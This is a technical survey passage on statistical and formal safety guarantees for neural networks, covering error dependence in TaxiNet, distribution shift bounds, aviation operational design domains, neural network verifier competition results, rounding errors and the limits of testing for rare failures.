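Repeated errors can also make the system itself less safe. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations in which a car could avoid a collision despite a low detection rate, as long as each gap in detection was short. A safety argument therefore has to limit the probability of harmful sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", which bounds the probability of a sequence in terms of error patterns in single frames. In its example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle cause the car to misjudge that vehicle's speed and make a dangerous left turn.

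*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability of such sequences for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

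Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. They sort the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, then use 11,108 images to count how often TaxiNet outputs one range when another is correct. It identifies the correct distance range for 62.4% of images and the correct heading range for 70.0%. A probabilistic model checker combines these error rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculates the probability of breaking either limit within a given number of steps.

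The analysis assumes that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. At each step, the probability of an error depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading, not directly on earlier errors. The model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that a joint table would remove.

The published tables show how much these assumptions matter. Consider an aircraft that is on the line and pointing straight ahead:

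1. TaxiNet correctly places it on the line (84.2%) but reports that it is pointing left (30.4%). The controller steers right.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. TaxiNet places it on the line (33.9%) and again reports that it is pointing left (10.7%). The controller steers right again, and the aircraft exceeds the heading limit.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.9%. The probability could be as high as 10.7%, the smallest of the four, if the same conditions cause both heading errors, or zero if no taxiway conditions produce both. The tables alone aren't enough to determine which figure is right, because they record one image at a time. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals, but these account for the limited number of images, not for dependence between steps.

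Lighting affects accuracy and can stay the same for many steps. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91.25% accurate on bright images but only 53.87% accurate on dark ones. Suppose that half of all taxiing takes place in each condition. If we use the average accuracy at every step, the probability of ten heading errors in a row is about 2 in a million. If the light stays the same throughout each run, it is about 220 in a million, and nearly all of that comes from the dark runs.

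Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each condition and combine the results. They can also bound the probability of failure when the order of the conditions is unknown. Using separate tables removes the dependence caused by lighting, but images taken in the same light may still share other causes of error, such as a dirty lens.

### Guarding each step

Păsăreanu and colleagues also check each image before the controller uses it. They use rules, learned from the activity of TaxiNet's neurons, to identify images on which the network's estimates are likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass. Among these, the share with the correct heading range rises to 76.0%, and the share with the correct distance range to 65.8%.

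When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. The model treats the ten attempts as independent. Since 17.9% of images fail, the model puts the probability of stopping at a given step at 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If low sun or a dirty lens caused the first failure, the next nine images would probably fail too, and the probability of stopping could be as high as 17.9%.

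A local robustness check could replace these rules, and Pasareanu suggests this in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* as a defence against adversarial examples. The 2023 study did not test it, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes. A robustness check could also pass every frame from a stretch of taxiway where TaxiNet's outputs are consistently wrong by a wide margin.

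Pasareanu's worst-case analysis allows TaxiNet's estimates to be wrong in any way, so it needs no error probabilities. It works out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. For example, when the aircraft is well to one side and pointing away from the line, three of the nine combinations of estimates are acceptable and the other six can lead to a failure. A monitor checks the estimates and moves the system to a safe state if they don't follow a safe sequence. Dependence between errors can't invalidate this guarantee, but it can affect how often the monitor interrupts the aircraft. The guarantee still relies on the models of the controller and the aircraft, and on a safe state being available.

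### Choosing tests after seeing results

A tester can also create dependence by using earlier results to decide what to test or report. If a tester repeats the 4,606-input test with new inputs until it passes, up to 100 times, a network with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% has a 63% chance of getting a certificate. Testing 100 such networks and reporting only one that passed is just as misleading.

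Repeated tests are acceptable if the developer plans for them. For example, the developer can use δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. The first attempt then needs 5,299 inputs and the tenth needs 11,537. The developer may retrain the network between attempts but must draw new inputs each time, because a network retrained on the failures might have learned the correct answers for only the old inputs.

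A tester who finds a failure and then samples mostly nearby will overestimate the failure rate. Avoiding difficult regions will lead to an underestimate. Importance sampling corrects for both biases. Using earlier results to choose the next cell is harmless if the tester draws new points inside it and counts every cell tested.

Choosing a group after the test can produce a false certificate too. Suppose a tester sorts inputs into 100 combinations of weather and scenery, draws 461 inputs from each, and finds that one has no failures. If the true failure rate is 1% in every group, about one group will pass by luck. To certify whichever groups pass, the tester must divide δ by 100, which raises the sample to 922 inputs per group.

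The ε-net theorem lets a tester choose both the radius and the confidence threshold after sampling, but the zero-failure rule doesn't allow this. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, similarly argue that an alarm threshold fitted to data does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, and recommend evaluating it on data not used to choose it.

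### Testing for independence

A tester can easily detect some dependence by measuring the correlation between consecutive frames, or by comparing how often two conditions fail together with the product of their separate failure rates. For a control system, the best test compares the model's predictions with complete runs. Cleaveland and colleagues did this with their 500 braking drives, and their predicted range contained the observed result for every bin width they tried. This supports the model, but a wide range can contain the observed result even when there is moderate dependence.

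Confirming independence is much harder when failures are rare. Suppose two safeguards each fail on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, both fail on one input in a million, but dependence could raise the joint failure rate to one in 1,000. A few thousand inputs would probably reveal the most extreme dependence. Showing that the joint rate is below two in a million would take about 2.3 million inputs without a joint failure. A tester with that many inputs could certify the combined system without assuming independence.

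Spotorno and colleagues warn that dividing a system into separately tested parts does not make the parts independent, because they may share sensors, hardware, training data or software tools. Engineers can look for such common causes in the design, but a statistical test can detect only those that vary in the data. In all 500 of Cleaveland and colleagues' drives, for example, the obstacle was the same red Toyota Prius. If the network had trouble recognising cars of another colour, it could miss such a car in frame after frame, and no analysis of those drives would reveal the problem.

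## Which inputs the guarantee covers

A sampled guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs, because ε is a probability under that distribution. If every obstacle in the tests is the same red car, the guarantee covers only encounters with that car. This is the main objection to sampling among researchers who want a proof for every input. Nobody knows the distribution of future inputs exactly, and it changes with the weather, the sensors and the users. The error probability δ does not account for either problem. A larger sample from the wrong distribution increases the tester's confidence without correcting the estimate.

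Supporters of sampling reply that most of the full input space is noise that no camera will produce. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) used a verifier to check whether a small digit classifier is always confident when it answers "7" or "8". The counterexamples were noise when the search covered every image of 10 × 10 pixels. Restricting the search to images that a learned model rated as typical produced counterexamples that looked like sevens and eights, which are far more useful to a developer.

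A faulty sensor can produce noise, so noise can be a realistic input for a network. Proofs and sampled guarantees therefore both require a decision about which inputs matter. For a proof, it is enough to specify the set of inputs, but a sampled guarantee also requires specifying how often each kind occurs.

### Four ways to supply the inputs

The simplest source of inputs is held-out data with added noise, which Blohm and colleagues used. It starts from real photographs and needs no further model. However, noisy copies of the same photograph are correlated. Because Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, the copies also don't show objects from new angles or in different light.

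A generative model can produce new images instead. In 2019, *Verification of Neural Networks* proposed joining an image generator to the classifier. The classifier is globally robust if, with probability at least 1 − ε over the generator's random input vector z, it correctly classifies the images produced by all vectors within distance r of z. Nearby vectors usually produce similar-looking digits, so this tests natural variation in shape as well as pixel noise. The tester can draw as many independent inputs as needed and knows the intended class of each.

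The generator introduces a new source of error because it may produce unrealistic images or omit some kinds of real ones. Five people judged 100 generated digits for the paper, and four of the images were either "rubbish" or incorrectly identified. A classifier that fails on 4% of such images may therefore not be at fault. Results also depend on the generator's training data. One small classifier scored 99.79% on the ordinary test set, 98.89% on images from a standard generator and 92.82% on images from a generator trained with rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Two generators trained in the same way on separate halves of a larger dataset gave similar results, but they would share any gaps in that dataset.

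*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also uses a learned network to represent real-world changes in the inputs. It includes this network in the property to be verified and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network.

A normalizing flow is a generator that also works in reverse, so it can calculate the probability density of any image. Abu Zaid and colleagues designed one, VeriFlow, that a verifier can analyse together with the classifier. Its layers are piecewise linear, and the flow stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. As a result, the highest-density images with total probability q correspond to a simple region of input vectors, those whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most some limit. If a verifier proves the property for that region, the failure probability under the flow's distribution is at most 1 − q, with no sampling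 error.

The experiments used q = 0.01, which is far from a useful value, and the tests of running time covered only part of that region, so a successful proof left at least 99% of the distribution unchecked. The region also contains very unusual points. With 100 coordinates from a standard Laplace distribution, q = 0.01 limits the sum of their absolute values to about 78. A verifier can put all 78 on one coordinate, whereas the largest coordinate in a random draw is usually about 5. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that verifiers tended to return such extreme points, which often produced unrealistic images. Using a different distribution for the input vectors reduced the problem. Abu Zaid and colleagues know of no theorem showing that flows of this kind can approximate every distribution.

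Li and colleagues want an input distribution to concentrate on meaningful inputs, rarely cross the true boundaries between classes, and be quick to sample. They generate handwritten characters with a probabilistic program, which lets experts build in their knowledge of how the inputs arise. A program for street scenes would have to describe everything a camera might record. Avoiding the true boundaries removes ambiguous inputs, such as a digit halfway between 4 and 9. A system in use will receive some of these, and networks often get them wrong, so the measured failure rate may be too low.

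### What a shift does to the bound

Let P be the probability of an event under the real distribution and P′ its probability under the distribution that supplied the sample. The total variation distance Λ is the largest difference between the two over all sets A of inputs:

Λ = sup |P(A) − P′(A)|.

If 0.5% of real inputs are night scenes and the sampling distribution contains none, Λ is at least 0.005. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that Λ is also the greatest advantage any detector can have in telling the two distributions apart. With Λ = 0.001 and equal numbers of inputs from each, the best possible detector would guess correctly only 50.05% of the time.

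Blohm and colleagues extend their guarantee to this situation. Suppose the sample contains no counterexample to a claim.

1. Under P′, an input is both confident and fragile with probability below ε. Under P, that probability can be at most Λ higher, so it is below ε + Λ.
2. Under P′, an input is confident with probability at least p_min. Under P, that probability can be at most Λ lower, so it is at least p_min − Λ.
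3. The share of confident inputs that are fragile under P is therefore below (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), provided that Λ is less than p_min.

The statistical confidence remains 1 − δ, because Λ does not depend on which sample the tester happened to draw.

This bound is slightly pessimistic because its two worst cases can't occur together. The worst shift moves probability Λ from confident, robust inputs to confident, fragile ones, which leaves the total probability of confident inputs unchanged. A sharper bound is therefore (ε + Λ)/p_min. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01.

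| Shift Λ | Bound from the theorem | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 12.2% | 11% |
| 0.002 | 26.3% | 21% |
| 0.005 | 102% (empty) | 51% |

More sampling cannot fix this, because at a shift of Λ = 0.001 even the sharper bound stays above 10% however small ε becomes. For a simple failure probability with no confidence condition, the bound is ε + Λ, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per input would require a shift smaller than 10⁻⁹.

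### Can anyone measure the shift?

In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) prove that samples alone cannot show that two continuous distributions are close in total variation. Any method that gives valid upper limits on this distance with 99% confidence must return the useless limit of 1 at least 99% of the time, even if the distributions are identical. Two finite samples of continuous data have no points in common, so they can't rule out that the distributions have no inputs in common.

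The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help. Hore and Barber cite a result that distinguishing Λ = 0 from a fixed positive value takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples when there are K possible inputs. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, K is about 10⁷³⁹⁸ and K^(2/3) is about 10⁴⁹³².

Lower limits on Λ are much easier to obtain. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives every input a score, for example from a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart, and compares how often the scores fall below a cut-off in each sample. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) estimates Λ from such a classifier's error rate, and proves how accurate the estimate is for Gaussian distributions. That proof does not cover photographs, which are not Gaussian. A poor classifier may also fail to separate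 two samples whose distributions differ.

Noisy copies of photographs fail this test. Image files normally store colour values as whole numbers, but adding Gaussian noise produces fractions unless the tester rounds them. A program that checks for fractions can then tell the noisy copies from the originals every time, so Λ is 1 and the theorem provides no guarantee.

The proof by Blohm and colleagues partly solves this problem. Their guarantee uses only the confidence and robust radius of each input, and the total variation distance between the distributions of those two numbers is never larger than Λ. This distance may be much smaller, because a network usually treats an image with fractional values almost the same as the rounded version. Only differences on the quadrants matter, and a tester can estimate those from samples.

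By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the probability of just one quadrant to within 0.001 at δ = 0.01 takes about 2.6 million real inputs. The ε-net theorem requires only 989,534 for ε = 10⁻⁴, so a tester with 2.6 million real inputs could apply the theorem to them directly and would not need the noisy copies.

Hore and Barber propose adding the same kind of random noise to both samples, which makes it possible to put a valid upper limit on the distance between the blurred distributions. This limit becomes weak in high dimensions unless the data vary in only a few directions. Such a limit could support a guarantee for a system that adds the same noise to every input before classifying it.

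### Allowing for a limited shift

Total variation treats any change to an image as a complete change, however small. Suppose a new camera alters every colour value by at most 2/255. Λ may be 1, but each new image is still within r = 2/255 of the one the old camera would have taken. If E is a fixed unsafe set and E_r contains every input within r of it, then

P(E) ≤ P′(E_r).

A local check with r = 2/255 on the old camera's images also bounds the failure probability for the new camera. If a share η of images change by more than r, the bound increases by η. This argument covers small changes to familiar scenes, but not new kinds of objects.

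*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) applies a similar idea to control systems. It samples only from the expected distribution, but enlarges the failure set so that the guarantee covers every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The method needs a Lipschitz constant to calculate the enlargement. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) also assumes a Wasserstein-type limit on the distribution shift, which the tester either chooses or estimates with a stated confidence.

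*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives guarantees for every distribution within a chosen distance, with total variation as one option. The paper says the size of the shift is often unknown in practice and treats it as an adjustable parameter. A tester can use such methods to find the largest shift under which a guarantee still holds, but needs other evidence that the real shift is smaller.

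### Attackers who choose the input

The hybrid method assumes that an attacker can alter an input but not choose it. Li and colleagues point out that a real adversary is not restricted to the neighbourhood of a given input. An attacker might choose the weather, the location or the object in front of the camera, and the effect on the guarantee depends on how much choice the attacker has:

- An attacker who controls one input in 1,000 creates a shift of at most Λ = 0.001, so the theorem still applies.
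- An attacker who can pick the worst of k random inputs raises the failure probability to at most kε. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and k = 10,000, the attacker could find a failure 63% of the time.
- An attacker who can choose any input needs only one failure to exist, and ε gives no protection.

Such inputs can be easy to find. *Verification of Neural Networks* describes two attacks that search a generator's random vectors for two similar vectors whose images the classifier puts in different classes. Both succeeded in less than a minute. Protecting against an attacker who can choose inputs freely requires a proof for every input the attacker could produce. A proof for typical images is not enough, because the attacker can choose an atypical one.

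### What aviation regulators ask

Aviation guidance starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an AI component may operate. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude, lighting, weather and geographical limits as possible parameters. An ODD does not specify how often each condition occurs, so it is closer to the input set of a proof than to an input distribution.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared domain. It also expects representative data, and its suggested questions for regulators include how operators detect data drift after deployment. EASA is still developing these requirements. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a new issue of its guidance in June 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*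 (2026) notes that developers have no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a standard table format for it.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's guidance as requiring test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) with the necessary "completeness and representativeness". These aims conflict when the number of tests is limited, because a representative sample contains few rare conditions, while Stefani and colleagues take completeness to mean covering every relevant combination of conditions, however unlikely. They argue that random sampling cannot guarantee such coverage.

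The alternative method was demonstrated on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It divides relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. Those four variables alone have about 6.1 million combinations, so the database of 1.97 million recorded states could fill at most a third of them. The method uses the physics of an encounter to remove combinations that are impossible or not critical, which reduces the space by about 60%. It then lists the combinations that still need a test.

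A combination counts as covered once a single state in it has been tested, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct behaviour throughout the combination. The network has so few inputs that a verifier could try to prove the property for every state in each combination. If every proof succeeded, the guarantee would not depend on the input distribution.

### Settling the matter for one system

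A network that takes images needs test data from its intended use. The developer can run it alongside the existing system, without letting it control anything, and draw test inputs at random from the recordings. If the developer tests each condition separately, they don't need to know how common each one is. If the failure probability is below ε in fog, at night and in every other listed condition, it is below ε for any mixture of them. With 100 conditions, ε = 0.001 and a total δ of 0.01, this takes 9,211 independent inputs per condition, or about 921,000 altogether. The inputs tested in each condition must still be representative of those the system will receive in that condition.

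The operator can repeat the robustness test after deployment without labelling any images, because neither the confidence score nor the robust radius depends on the true class. Each month, the operator could draw about 53,000 inputs at random from everything the system received and check one fixed claim on each. If all pass, fewer than one in 10,000 of that month's inputs violate the claim, at δ = 0.005. Correlation between frames does not affect this result, because the inputs are drawn at random from the full month's record. The result covers only inputs already received, so relying on it for the next month still requires an assumption about how much conditions will change.

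## Whether the local check can be trusted

An operator who tests 53,000 inputs a month learns how many of them pass the local check. If the check makes mistakes, this count isn't the same as the number of robust inputs. Attacks and verifiers usually err in opposite directions.

### Overstated and understated radii

Suppose the nearest counterexample to a photograph is at distance 0.02. An attack that misses it and finds another at 0.03 overstates the robust radius, so a global bound based on attacks may be false. A sound verifier that can prove robustness only up to 0.012 understates the radius, so a global bound based on its proofs is true but may be much weaker than necessary.

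Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 local checks on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, timed out on 4.99% of them. Those timeouts took about 35 days of computing. If timeouts count as failures, the zero-failure rule is useless, because a run of 4,606 inputs would almost certainly include some.

Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. For the CIFAR-10 network trained so that proofs would succeed, the true share of correct and robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version has 60.28% proved and 14.33% undecided, so its true share is between 60.28% and 74.61% and could be higher or lower than the first network's.

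### What a wrong pass does to the bound

Let p be the probability that a random input has a counterexample within distance r. Let η be the probability that an input has such a counterexample and the check passes it anyway. Every input with a counterexample either fails the check or passes wrongly, so

p ≤ P(check fails) + η.

If sampling shows that the check fails with probability below ε, then p is below ε + η. A larger sample can reduce ε but not η. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.0011, eleven times ε.

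The tester can't estimate η from the check's own output, because a wrong pass looks the same as a correct one. A more reliable check on some of the same inputs would reveal wrong passes, but the tester could use that check instead. If an exact verifier proves robustness at m random inputs, the zero-failure rule already puts p below ln(1/δ)/m. An attack that finds no counterexamples at a million other inputs improves this guarantee only if the tester knows how often the attack succeeds when a counterexample exists.

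Let q be that success rate, the share of inputs with counterexamples that the check rejects. The check rejects an input with probability at least qp, so p is below ε/q. If q = 0.8, this bound is only 25% higher than ε. SuperSimple, the minimal tool in the 2026 competition, found counterexamples to 81% of the false ACAS Xu properties.

But q can also be zero. The competition includes 60 synthetic problems, some with counterexamples that the designers hid from gradient-based attacks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60, while SuperSimple found none. If all of a network's counterexamples were of this kind, even a million failed attacks of SuperSimple's type would provide no guarantee.

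### Verifiers in the 2026 competition

A sound verifier has q = 1, because it never passes an input that has a counterexample. The competition gives some evidence of how close real tools come to this. Its main track had 3,373 problems, with networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple.

| Tool | Problems settled | Share | Answers penalised |
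|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

The shares of problems settled depend on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 90.9% of the rest. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for the largest network, the image classifier VGG16, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

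A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. The penalty totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only false proofs increase η. Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's came from the set with hidden counterexamples.

For most problems the organisers do not know the correct answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. ACT received no penalty, but nobody has confirmed the extra 77 results.

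Even a perfect record would not show that a verifier's rate of false proofs is below a small ε. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs without a penalty. If these were a random sample of the proofs a tester needs, and the organisers had caught every false one, the zero-failure rule would put Vibecheck's rate of false proofs below 0.24% at δ = 0.01. That bound is 24 times an ε of 10⁻⁴.

### Problems with known answers

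Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction. One type uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same value s plus different constants. For example, max(0, s + 0.1) − max(0, s) is never negative. If s lies between −1 and 1, the true difference is between 0 and 0.1, but an interval calculation that treats the two ReLUs separately gives −1 to 1.1. The network adds many such differences to the correct class's score, so it is robust everywhere, but a verifier that doesn't account for the shared s can't prove it.

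Another type of problem starts with an ordinary network. An optimiser computes the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, and the problem uses a radius just below that distance.

Five verifiers had 600 seconds per problem. The last column covers timeouts, errors and false claims that the network is not robust.

| Verifier | Proved | Network type not supported | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
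| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 0 | 37 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 18 | 47 |
| Marabou | 122 | 57 | 46 |
| nnenum | 105 | 98 | 22 |

Several verifiers falsely reported counterexamples when the radius was 99.9% of the exact limit. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. A global bound is still valid with such errors, though weaker.

A test containing only robust problems cannot reveal a false proof, so Troxell and colleagues ran a separate test with radii just above the exact limit, where a counterexample must exist. One popular verifier "proved" some of these networks robust because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug. Robustness checks commonly use such conditions because a counterexample may belong to any of the other classes. A tester using that version for the local check could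 have certified fragile inputs without any warning.

### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines. When two classes are almost tied, the deployed network may choose a class that the proof had ruled out.

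Verifiers also round their calculations, so they may "prove" a property that narrowly fails. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but make no such claim for its faster mode on graphics processors. Troxell and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard on exploiting rounding errors in verified networks.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification but were within a small tolerance of it, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly. If its output misses the threshold by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference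 software for judging also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case may depend on how that software runs the network.

A safety margin can protect the guarantee against rounding errors. If rounding changes each class score by at most β, a proof that the predicted class leads by more than 2β in exact arithmetic also shows that the deployed network predicts that class. The verifier must also account for its own rounding. Searching for the largest provable radius removes this margin, because the proven lead shrinks to almost nothing at that radius. The risk is greatest with an exact solver. Bound propagation usually underestimates the lead, so the true lead is often large enough to outweigh rounding errors.

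### Using samples inside the verifier

Bound propagation often gives up because it overestimates the range of values that each ReLU can receive. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate these ranges by sampling instead. Their method, PT-LiRPA, has four steps:

1. Draw random inputs from the neighbourhood, typically 350,000, and run the network on them.
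2. Record the smallest and largest value that each ReLU receives.
3. Widen each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between its most extreme values.
4. Give the ranges to a verifier such as CROWN, which uses them to bound the output over the whole neighbourhood.

With narrower ranges, more ReLUs are certain to be active or inactive, so they need no approximation, and the linear bounds for the others are tighter. In a small example from the paper, the true output ranges from −33 to 18.9. CROWN alone gives bounds of −42 to 24.3, and CROWN with PT-LiRPA gives −34.9 to 24.3.

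PT-LiRPA made its largest gains on a CIFAR-10 network tested on ten images. Its average certified radius was 0.00874, which is 3.31 times the 0.00264 reported for PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic method, and 3.62 times the radius from CROWN. On one MNIST network, PT-LiRPA and PROVEN had almost equal radii, at 0.0558 and 0.0556. PT-LiRPA's radii were 1.4 to 1.9 times those from newer versions of CROWN.

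The conventional verifier α,β-CROWN left six of 24 image problems from the 2022 competition undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it reported all six as robust, but there were no exact answers to check these results against.

These certificates are meant to hold with at least 99% confidence. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most p₀, the union bound implies that all the ranges for m ReLUs are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp₀. For 1,024 ReLUs, 99% confidence requires p₀ to be about 5 in a million. But on an MNIST network with at least that many ReLUs, the margins became so wide at p₀ below 0.005 that PT-LiRPA's bounds were looser than those of α-CROWN, a refined version of CROWN. The value of 1 − 2mp₀ is negative at p₀ = 0.005, so there is no guarantee. The MNIST result is hard to reconcile with the large gains reported at 99% confidence.

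Sampling also rarely reaches extreme values when there are many inputs. Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of 784 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1. The maximum is 784, but under uniform sampling the sum's standard deviation is 16, and the largest of 350,000 samples would be about 75. In the paper's tests with this sample size, the added margin averaged about 8% of the observed extreme, but this example needs more than 900%. The theorem behind the margin describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and 350,000 samples are far too few in 784 dimensions.

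A verifier can calculate the range in this example exactly, but not the ranges in deeper layers, where sampling has the same weakness. The final bound may still be correct, because step 4 considers the worst case over the whole neighbourhood. For one image and one MNIST network, Marzari and colleagues confirmed that the computed output ranges contained the exact ranges.

### Thousands of fallible certificates

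Even if PT-LiRPA's 99% confidence held for every input, up to 46 of 4,606 certificates could be wrong on average. By the union bound, an error probability of about 2 in a million for each certificate would give 99% confidence that all of them are correct.

A bound on the overall failure probability requires much less. If PT-LiRPA draws new samples for each check, it has at least a 99% chance of rejecting any input that has a counterexample. Then q is at least 0.99, and the bound ε/q is 0.00101 instead of 0.001. Occasional random errors in the local check therefore barely change the bound.

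Systematic errors are much more dangerous. If random samples miss the same harmful directions in every neighbourhood, q could be close to zero, and checking more inputs would not help. Bugs and rounding errors can be systematic too.

### Comparing attacks and proofs on the same inputs

A tester can choose between an attack and a verifier by running both on the same random inputs. The true robust radius lies between the radius the verifier proves and the distance to the counterexample the attack finds. The choice matters little if these two distances are close for nearly every input, but if they are often far apart, the tester needs a more precise verifier to find out which one is far from the true radius.

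Using the faster attack on a large sample requires a lower bound on q. To get one, the tester can run the attack on inputs for which a complete verifier has found a counterexample, and count how many it rejects. If it rejects 47 out of 47, q is above 0.9 at δ = 0.01, so the global bound is at most a ninth higher than ε. This test's chance of error adds to the δ of the main sample.

Finding 47 such inputs may be difficult. If one input in 10,000 has a counterexample, it would take about 470,000 complete checks. A larger radius makes counterexamples more common, but the tester must then assume that the attack succeeds as often at the original radius. Leaving out inputs on which the verifier times out could make the attack look better than it is, because those inputs may contain the counterexamples that are hardest to find.

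An attack can also show that a verifier's proof is wrong, by finding a valid counterexample in a neighbourhood that the verifier reported as robust, but a failed attack does not confirm the proof. A better safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, independent program can check. The competition requires evidence only for counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs would cover each result, whereas the Isabelle proof for TwoSafe covers a theorem behind the method, not its implementation.

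## Failures too rare or too well hidden to be sampled

Even if the local check never errs, the zero-failure rule requires about 4.6 billion independent passes to show with 99% confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹. The computation is manageable for a small controller. At the speed Marzari and colleagues sampled an ACAS Xu network, that many runs would take about 46 minutes. It is much harder to draw the inputs from a distribution that matches real flights to within one part in a billion.

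### What testing alone can show

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ is per hour of operation, and hours of realistic operation are far harder to obtain than runs of a network. A test of 4.6 billion hours would take about 525,000 years, or more than 50 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. In 1993, Butler and Finelli used similar arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also rejected running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs, because confirming that the programs fail independently would take about as much testing as the whole system.

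Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by calculating how likely a system is to keep working after a test with no failures. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of running another billion. Strong prior evidence that the design is sound would improve these odds, but then very little of the confidence would come from the test.

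Local checks alone do not reduce the number of passes. They would help if unsafe sets in real data grew as fast as the isoperimetric bound requires for Gaussian inputs, but nobody has shown that these sets do.

Adaptive multilevel splitting reduces the number of samples needed. According to the formulas in *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 180,000 samples instead of 100 billion. The *SCARCE* version learns from labelled examples how to measure closeness to failure, so nobody has to design that measure by hand.

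SCARCE also has a guarantee, but it limits how far the estimate p̂ could be above the true failure probability p, while a safety claim needs a limit on how far it could be below. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, the ratio p̂/p averages at most 1, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the tester can be 99% confident that p̂ is less than 100p. If splitting never reaches one group of failures, the estimate may be far too low without violating the guarantee.

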